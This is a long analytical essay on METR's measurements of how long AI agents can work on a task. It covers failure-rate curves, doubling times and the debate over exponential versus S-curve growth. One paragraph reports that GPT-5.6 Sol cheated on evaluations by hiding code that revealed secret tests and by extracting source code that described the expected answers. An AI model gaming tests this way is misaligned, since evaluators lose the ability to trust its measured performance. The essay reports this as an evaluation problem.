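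Claude Opus 4.5 fits the constant-failure-rate model badly. Its 50% horizon on METR's first set of tasks was 289 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes, or 0.09 times the 50% horizon. The 50% horizon was a record, but the 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

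The 50% figure is very uncertain. In a January note, METR (2026) put the lower end of its range at 1 hour 49 minutes, which would raise the ratio to 0.25 if the 80% figure stayed the same. But Claude Opus 4.6 later showed a similar gap on the enlarged set of tasks, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and a ratio of 0.10. This evidence is only partly independent because the two sets share many tasks.

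### What the misfit may mean

One possible explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which statisticians use for failure rates that change over time:

success rate = exp(−(t/λ)^κ).

Here λ sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If κ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* explains that this persuaded Ord to abandon the constant rate. On a Weibull curve, the 80% horizon is 0.32^(1/κ) times the 50% horizon, so a ratio of 0.09 requires κ to be about 0.48. Ord was puzzled that the fitted κ for Opus 4.5 was nevertheless close to that of other models.

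The choice of curve matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 gives 15 seconds. METR's own curve gives a third answer. Hamilton found that METR's curve fitted seven models better than the Weibull curve and seven worse, so we can't determine from the data how long a task an agent can complete 99% of the time.

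A falling curve can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord pointed out in his original paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Over the whole set, its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes and its 50% horizon about 3 hours, a ratio of 0.22, even though the failure rate never changes within any task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that on METR's type of curve, any ratio of one quarter or less could arise this way.

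Tasks of equal length seem to differ a great deal in difficulty. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that an AI's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) also found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so the time a task takes a person is not a consistent measure of the number of steps at which an AI can fail.

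Zhao used repeated attempts to test whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a comparable two-hour task. If the rate falls, succeeding twice at the one-hour task is harder, because the second hour of the long task is safer than the first. Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. The data pointed to a rising rate for the five leading models in METR's first set, but in the newer set this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The test assumes, among other things, that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, which can't be confirmed from the data. Even clear evidence of a rising rate could mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than the time people need, rather than that risk rises during a task.

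METR's method of fitting the curve also accounts for part of the gap. The curve assumes almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures on easy tasks flatten it, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) counted all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours, which raised the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon from 0.10 to over 0.22. Errors in the estimated human times have a similar effect. An uncertain correction for them gives a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17.

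Other analysts disagree about whether METR's 80% horizons are too long or too short. Moss puts the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at under one minute, after allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own similar model gave recent systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The low ratios are good evidence against a single half-life for all tasks, but weak evidence about how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task.

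### Why abilities can seem to appear suddenly

The same arithmetic can turn steady improvement into an apparent jump. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models' performance. That would be a serious problem for forecasting, because a smooth trend would not show that they were coming.

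Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a product of the scoring. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they argued that scores that count only a fully correct answer rise sharply with scale, while the probability that the model gives to each correct token improves smoothly. The 20-step task in the table behaves similarly. Success goes from 0.004% to 1.2% with the first tenfold increase in compute, and either figure would be hard to tell from zero on a test of a hundred questions. Two more tenfold increases take it to 36%. Accuracy per step rises smoothly throughout, with the largest gain at the start. A forecaster could have predicted the jump from the single-step accuracy of small models, but not from their whole-task scores, which would all have been about zero.

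Later work supports this explanation for some abilities but not all. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports that more continuous scoring removed the abruptness of some abilities on Wei and colleagues' list. It also mentions the argument that larger models just make better use of examples and instructions in a prompt, which is a predictable improvement. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, finds that some discontinuities persist under continuous scoring. For example, training runs that differ only in their random starting values can fall into two groups, so the average over many runs rises gradually while individual models jump.

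Abrupt changes also occur within a single training run. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Olsson and colleagues' study of 34 models, in which every model with more than one layer abruptly improved at using earlier parts of a text after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The review also describes the view that models perform at chance on a difficult task until their pretraining loss falls below a critical value. If so, scaling laws could predict when a larger model will reach a given loss, but forecasters would not know what loss a new ability requires until some model had reached it.

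A jump caused by scoring can still matter in practice, because many real tasks are all-or-nothing. A program that fails at one of its twenty steps may be useless. But the size of one jump doesn't reliably predict the size of the next. On the 20-step task, successive tenfold increases in compute add about 1, 11, 24, 24 and 17 percentage points, even though each increase halves the error rate per step. The gain from one model generation to the next on a single benchmark therefore depends heavily on the older model's score.

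## The record of how long a task AI can complete

METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence that AI's capabilities, and not just the resources behind them, have grown exponentially. On METR's software and research tasks, the length of task that the best models complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and it has grown faster since 2024. By spring 2026, the best models could complete nearly all of METR's tasks, so the highest estimates are the least certain.

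### How METR measures a time horizon

No single benchmark is easy enough for GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for a model that writes complex programs. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks and measured the difficulty of every task by the time a human expert needs to complete it, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

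*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) began with 170 tasks. Sixty-six take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. The other seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

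Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human timings.

Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, using software tools, and a program scored the results. Kwa and colleagues counted each attempt as a success or a failure and fitted a logistic curve to each model's record:

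success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, which is roughly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Some tasks are close variants of each other, so the fit gives each task less weight the more variants it has, and four variants together count as much as two unrelated tasks.

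The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, which represents exponential growth on this scale. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model can work unattended. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates with new results, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Each task has to be a single piece of work that people couldn't easily divide among themselves, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. A 50% horizon doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance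 of success on every task of that length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons may have grown partly because models have become better at recovering from mistakes, as well as at avoiding them. Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31 failed attempts, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. The comparison is imperfect because o1 was failing at harder tasks.

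### The measured values

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original task suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts only five research-engineering problems in the new suite from the set that supplied seven to the original.

On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. The correction lowered Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 minutes to 293 and Claude Opus 4.6's from 14.5 hours to about 12. Lee (2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for the corrected Opus 4.6 value in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

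The table shows 50% horizons that METR published up to May 2026, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Release | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | March correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | Before |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 min (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5) | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) | Before |
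| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) | Before |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 min (44–144) | 101 min (58–170) | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours (5–66) | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | tested March 2026 | – | at least 16 hours | After |

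The growth rate is more certain than any single model's horizon. All the models attempt the same tasks, so if the one-hour tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too high. This error moves the whole trend line up or down but has much less effect on its slope. Individual horizons depend heavily on the tasks and the fitting method. METR has put o3's at 110, 94 and 121 minutes at different times.

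### Why the doubling time depends on the starting date

METR's doubling times range from about seven months to less than three. The table adds the yearly growth that each one implies.

| Models included | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4-fold |
| 2019 to November 2025 | Original | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6-fold |
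| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold |

A later starting date gives a shorter doubling time largely because horizons hardly grew in 2023. On the newer suite, the two versions of GPT-4 have almost the same horizon, although OpenAI released them eight months apart. Between the first version and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 6.5 times in 32 months, or once every 4.9 months. Measured from the second version, the same number of doublings took 24 months, or 3.7 months each. A later start also leaves fewer models to fit, and Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their estimate for 2024 and 2025 because it rested on seven models.

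The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. For models since 2023, the new suite shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131. It lowered the estimated horizons of the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. Both changes made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

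Part of the speed-up in 2024 may come from measuring tasks by how long they take humans. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. The horizon crossed most of this range in 2024, rising from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 to about 40 with o1 that December, so a modest improvement in the models could have produced a large rise. But the horizon kept growing fast above this range, doubling about every 3.7 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later.

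Most later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. Moss's figure is 4.3 months, and *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January release, gives four months for models from 2024 and 2025 and three months for models from 2025 alone. It combines these into a doubling time of 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year. It attributes this pace to developers rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a low base, and forecasts that the doubling time will return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. Two years at the faster pace would still leave horizons about ten times as long as two years at the slower one.

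A doubling time of seven months therefore fairly summarizes the whole record, and one of about four months fairly summarizes the years since GPT-4. The 89-day figure is the least reliable because it covers the shortest period and starts at the end of the flat stretch.

### A two-year extrapolation

If a horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every D months, then after T months it is

H = H₀ · 2^(T/D).

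The table starts from METR's January figure of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 and extends the trend two years from that model's release in November 2025. It converts hours into working weeks of 40 hours and working months of 167 hours, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does in similar projections.

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Horizon in November 2027 | Working time | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
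|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | 57 hours | a week and a half | October 2028 |
| 4 months | 6 | 341 hours | two months | July 2027 |
| 89 days | 8.2 | 1,570 hours | nine months | February 2027 |

The highest of the three results is about 27 times the lowest. Uncertainty about the starting value matters less, because the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 is only 4.3 times the lower end. That is about two doublings, which moves any projected date by eight or nine months if the horizon doubles every four months.

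Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5 and gave an early test of these rates. Extrapolating from the corrected value of 293 minutes with the three doubling times gives horizons of 6.2, 7.4 and 8.6 hours. METR's estimate of 12 hours is higher than all three, but its interval of 5 to 66 hours includes them, so a single new model can't show which rate is right.

Kwa and colleagues made a similar projection in 2025. Their long-run trend reached 167 hours around mid-2029, and the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 gave a 50% chance of reaching it by some time in 2027. They said most of their uncertainty came from whether the trend would change and whether it applied to real work, which the calculation did not cover. They thought training models to act as agents and automating AI research would probably speed up growth, while limits on adding compute could slow it.

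### Why the measure reached its limit in 2026

METR needs both tasks that a model usually completes and tasks it usually fails to estimate the model's 50% horizon. If the model can do most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve falls to 50% at a length beyond them, and a few successes or failures can change the estimate by many hours. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks that determined the original horizons took people eight hours or less.

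Time Horizon 1.1 only partly solved the problem. At its release, METR noted that the latest models failed relatively few of its tasks. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not set a tight upper limit on its ability from the data. The top of its interval is more than five times the estimate. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR wrote, as Lee reports. When METR added the early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

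Cheating makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. An evaluator can count such an attempt as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success, and each choice gives a different horizon. METR found that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

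METR has since put more weight on individual difficult tasks. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on five such tasks, including a constrained version of a popular contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. Results like these show whether a model can do a particular kind of research work, but they don't extend a trend line that goes back to 2019.

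### Unrealistic tasks and few human testers

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's results reveal almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers, because the tasks are too artificial. A program can score all of them, none involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry a severe penalty for mistakes. Kwa and colleagues had listed these differences themselves.

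METR had also tested whether such differences affect the trend. It rated its longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as novelty and a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This only partly answers Witkin, because even the messier tasks came from METR's own suite and were scored automatically.

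Other evidence shows that automatic scoring can make models look more useful than they are. One of METR's *Notes* reports that the maintainers of real software projects would have rejected about half of the fixes that recent AI agents had written for those projects, though all of them had passed the automatic tests. Naam also reports much shorter horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Witkin's objection is therefore a strong reason not to treat a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of an employee's work. It is a weaker reason to doubt the growth rate, which could be similar on harder or messier tasks even if the horizons are much shorter.

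Witkin also objects that METR relied on a very small and biased group of human testers. For the tasks longer than a minute, Kwa and colleagues had 558 human attempts, of which 286 succeeded, or between three and four successes for each task that people had timed. Ignoring failed attempts probably makes tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical tester, while the testers' unfamiliarity with the projects makes tasks look longer. On a small set of problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI models' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer.

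If all the human times were wrong by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. Even a tenfold error, or 3.3 doublings, would move a forecast by just under two years at the seven-month rate. But the error may vary between tasks. METR estimated the lengths of most of its longest tasks without timing anyone. If those estimates are too high, they inflate the horizons of the newest models most and make recent growth look too fast.

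### The 50% mark and the focus on software

The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but thinks the measure built on them is flawed. He objects to measuring a problem's difficulty by human time, and to rating an AI system by the problems it gets right only half the time. One task, a program to match and process payments, has a 3,000-word specification and a human time of 23 hours 37 minutes. Marcus also criticises METR's social media posts for leaving out the paper's qualifications, and forecasters for extending a result about software to the messiest kinds of mental work.

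METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The choice of threshold also made little difference to the growth rate in the original data. But a model that fails half the time may still be of little use. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that high reliability matters most when success is hard to check or failure has serious consequences. It matters less in software, because tests catch many errors and backups make most mistakes reversible.

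Marcus is right that a horizon measured on software doesn't carry over to other work. METR says its follow-up research found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Nguyen and Fithian's results also give some support to Marcus's doubt about human time as a measure of difficulty for AI. The two researchers suggest publishing each set of horizons with graphs that show how well human time predicts that difficulty.

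### Noise in the newest results

Lee argues that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. The horizon of Opus 4.6 was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but measurement noise could account for much of the difference. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon lay close to a straight line through those of o3 and GPT-5.2, which suggests that noise raised its 50% horizon. Noise in the Opus 4.6 measurement doesn't explain the whole speed-up, because METR calculated the 131-day doubling time before that model came out.

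Harder tasks could reduce the noise, but Lee sees a deeper problem in that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while people at work often have to decide what needs doing and may disagree about whether the result is good. METR has begun to test for this, and published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

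Models did less well on tasks that require judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated the work of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

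## Whether the record fits an exponential or an S-curve

The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly exponential, so the steady doubling in METR's record doesn't show how long the growth will last. In a February 2026 paper, Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania argued that an S-curve fits the same record at least as well. Later models have far exceeded the ceiling of the paper's simplest curve. Its broader claim, that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, has held up better. Horizons also grew faster than the long-run exponential trend predicted.

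### Several curves through the same points

Ge and colleagues used METR's original estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted a logistic curve directly to the 50% horizons:

h = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))).

Here h is the horizon at time t, t₀ is the date of the inflection point, and K and k are again the ceiling and the early growth rate. Their fit put t₀ at 6 June 2025, so growth had already begun to level off. METR's own S-curve fit had put the inflection far in the future.

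They also built a model with two parts. One curve describes the ability of the base model, and a second describes the extra ability that comes from training it to reason. The horizon is proportional to

base × (1 + c · reasoning),

where c sets how much reasoning adds. For models without reasoning, the bracket equals 1. With an S-curve for each part, the inflection points fell on 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues also tried exponentials and splines (flexible curves pieced together from polynomials).

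The table gives each fit's mean squared error in squared minutes. Its square root is the fit's typical error in minutes.

| Curve | What the fit was chosen to match | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple S-curve | Horizons in minutes | 27 | 5 min |
| Two S-curves multiplied | Successes and failures on tasks | 204 | 14 min |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of the horizons | 340 | 18 min |
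| Two splines multiplied | Successes and failures on tasks | 512 | 23 min |
| Two exponentials multiplied | Successes and failures on tasks | 2,875 | 54 min |

The simple S-curve has by far the smallest error, but scoring by squared error in minutes favours it. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so predicting twice the true value counts equally for a 2-second horizon and a 2-hour one. In squared minutes, that mistake adds about 0.001 to the total for the 2-second horizon and 14,400 for the 2-hour one. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. A single miss of 71 minutes would add as much error as METR's exponential has across all 15 models.

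On a logarithmic scale, the simple S-curve would fit the record very badly. It describes 2024 and 2025 well but misses the earlier years by very large factors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes about three months before the curve's inflection point. To pass near that value, the curve must have doubled every two to three months in its early stage. At that rate, it would put GPT-2's horizon in 2019 far below a thousandth of a second, whereas METR measured about two seconds.

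The fitting method also affects the other scores. Two exponentials multiplied together can reproduce METR's single exponential almost exactly if the reasoning part is close to zero. Yet their error is more than eight times that of the single exponential, so the shape of the curve can't explain the difference. Ge and colleagues say the comparison is not rigorous, because their two-part model has more parameters and the fits had different targets. They also scored every curve on the data used to fit it.

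A fairer test is to fit each curve to early data and score its predictions of later data. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with eight curves and four measures of ability, including METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale. For the horizons, the ECI and an index of mathematics tests, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. For the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line predicted best.

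Epoch AI's result supports treating reasoning as a separate source of progress, as Ge and colleagues do. But straight lines on a logarithmic scale show no sign of a bend. The test can't directly reject an S-curve, because none of the eight curves was one.

### The ceiling and the models that followed

Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling of their simple S-curve, but a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. The inflection falls between the releases of o3, with a horizon of 94 minutes, and GPT-5, with a horizon of 138 minutes. If the curve passes close to both, its ceiling is between 3.1 and 4.6 hours.

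The published mean squared error of 27 limits how high the curve can level off. Across 15 models, the total squared error is about 410, so the curve can't miss any single model by more than about 20 minutes. It was therefore at 158 minutes or less when GPT-5 came out, and lower still at the inflection. The curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection, so its ceiling is below about 5.3 hours.

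METR had already published a higher measurement when the paper appeared. On 19 December 2025 it added Claude Opus 4.5 to its public record with a horizon of 289 minutes. That model is not among the 15 models, and its confidence interval started at 110 minutes, so the measurement did not refute the curve. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February with a horizon of about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

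Part of this gap exists because METR changed its task suite. On the newer suite, o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes and GPT-5 has one of 214 minutes, so the same reasoning puts the ceiling between 4 and 7 hours. Opus 4.6's horizon is still well above that range, but its confidence interval is wide, so this single result is weak evidence.

The gap has since become much larger. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information on METR's November update. According to that report, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The table compares the working-week figure with what each curve would have predicted for Astra's release in September 2026, starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025.

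| Basis | Horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Simple S-curve, adjusted to the newer suite | no more than 4 to 7 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 13 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 33 hours |
| Reported for GPT-6 Astra | about a working week (40 hours) |

The figure for Astra is second-hand, and METR had added much longer tasks by then, so the comparison is rough. But the figure would have to be about six times too high for the S-curve's forecast to be right. The forecast from doubling every seven months was also too low, by a factor of about three. Doubling every four months comes closest, though analysts estimated that rate partly from models released during the same period.

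### Several S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues' two-part model rests on the argument that a technology can keep growing exponentially while each method behind it levels off, as long as new methods arrive in time. In their account, larger models and more data drove progress until those gains became too expensive, after which reasoning drove it. Anyone who extends METR's trend is in effect predicting further breakthroughs of the same size.

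They prove a theorem about a simplified case in which several S-curves of equal steepness, with evenly spaced inflection points, are multiplied together. Far below its ceiling, each S-curve is nearly an exponential, and the product of several exponentials is a faster exponential. Suppose three methods each double their contribution every year. While all three are growing, the product doubles every four months. After the first levels off, the product doubles every six months; after the second, every twelve months; and after the third, it stops growing.

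This growth looks exponential over any short period. Over a longer one, the doubling time should lengthen after each bend, but in METR's record it has shortened since 2023. The simplified case assumes that every method contributes from the start, whereas in the fitted model reasoning starts contributing late, which can speed growth up again. The theorem shows that a plateau can follow a long run of apparently exponential growth, but it can't be used to predict when, because nobody knows how many methods are still to come.

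Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, describes the air speed record as the product of three or four generations of engine, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each type until it approached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The last type reached about 3,500 kilometres per hour. The record has stood since because no one had enough economic reason to develop a faster successor, and regulation did not favour one either. Ge and colleagues warn that growth in AI could also end because no new method arrives.

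Their fitted model put the next bend at 6 June 2026 and stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July. One seven-month doubling from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes gives about 5.4 hours in June 2026. If the base curve had nearly levelled off by then, the ceiling would be about twice that, or 11 hours. This reconstruction is rough, but Opus 4.6 was already at 12 hours in February, and a working week is well above either figure.

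METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, and this estimate shows no bend in mid-2026 either. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the estimate draws on the company's own version of the ECI, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If AI itself explains most of the speed-up, as METR believes, AI-assisted research may be the kind of new method that the two-part model requires. The evidence comes from one company, includes unreleased models, and can't show how long the speed-up will last.

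### Why a bend is hard to see in advance

An S-curve's early values contain almost no information about its ceiling. Long before the inflection, the logistic formula reduces to

h ≈ K · e^(−k·t₀) · e^(k·t).

Data from this period determine k and the product K · e^(−k·t₀), but not the ceiling K and the inflection point t₀ separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection one doubling time later leaves the early curve unchanged. With a doubling time of four months, ceilings of 10 hours and 10,000 hours fit the early data equally well, with inflection points about 40 months apart. METR says it did not fit an S-curve to its record because small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings when only the left side of the curve is available.

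The next table shows when an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours diverges from an exponential. Time is measured from the S-curve's inflection point, in units of its early doubling time.

| Doubling times from the inflection | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (hours) | 12.5 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| S-curve (hours) | 11.1 | 20 | 33.3 | 50 | 66.7 | 80 | 88.9 |

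At its inflection point, the S-curve is at half the value of the exponential. METR's original confidence interval for GPT-5's time horizon spanned a factor of about four, so one measurement could not reliably distinguish the two curves. Two doubling times later, or eight months if horizons double every four months, the exponential is five times higher and the difference is easy to see. Forecasters should therefore be able to recognise a real plateau within about a year of the inflection, provided they still have tasks hard enough to measure the best models.

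A lengthening doubling time is a more useful warning than the inflection date. The growth rate of a logistic curve has halved by its inflection point, so the doubling time is twice as long as it was early on. METR's measurements after June 2025 show no such slowdown. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 3.4 months.

METR's method doesn't force this growth to look exponential. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates and uses the dates only to plot them. They criticize individual estimates but don't challenge the exponential growth.

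The general argument that nothing grows exponentially forever has the same weakness as an S-curve fitted too early, because neither reliably shows where growth will level off. The forum essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* lists five limits on AI: compute, algorithms, data, the pace of scientific experiments and the unpredictability of the world. It argues that one binding limit is enough to stop exponential growth, and predicts that the curve will flatten around the level of human knowledge. One reader agreed that progress would probably follow an S-curve but expected it to level off far above human ability.

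### Alexander's reply

Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, but he objects to assuming that the bend comes just when someone happens to be analysing the data. His main example is Ge and colleagues' curve. The next model released after their analysis fell far from it. He adds two older examples of forecasters who expected a trend to flatten too soon.

The first concerns solar power. The International Energy Agency (which Alexander calls the "World Energy Organization") repeatedly expected new installations to level off or even decline. Deployment instead kept growing at about the same rate, and the agency repeated the mistake from a higher starting point in each new forecast. The second concerns birth rates. In countries where they were falling steadily, the United Nations kept wrongly predicting that the fall would slow. Alexander grants that birth rates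 must flatten eventually and says that South Korea's may have done so in the previous year, while Colombia's and Chile's were still falling.

These cases show that experts can expect a plateau too early for many years in a row, but not how often this happens, because Alexander chose them as notable mistakes. In his own air speed example, growth did stop, and someone who had extended that trend would have been badly wrong.

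He recommends predicting the end of a trend from the process that produces it. An epidemic's course depends on how fast the disease spreads, how likely patients are to recover and how many people can still catch it. An engineer could have worked out the top speed of the last type of jet engine, and an economist could have judged whether any country would pay for a better one. For AI, forecasters can estimate how fast companies will build data centres, but they understand much less about why scaling laws hold or how long researchers will keep finding new methods.

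Ge and colleagues reach almost the same conclusion, writing that judging whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is likely requires knowledge of the field. *METR Time Horizons* uses such knowledge when it predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 based on the limits on expanding reinforcement learning. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026 shows no slowdown yet, but the forecast extends through 2027.

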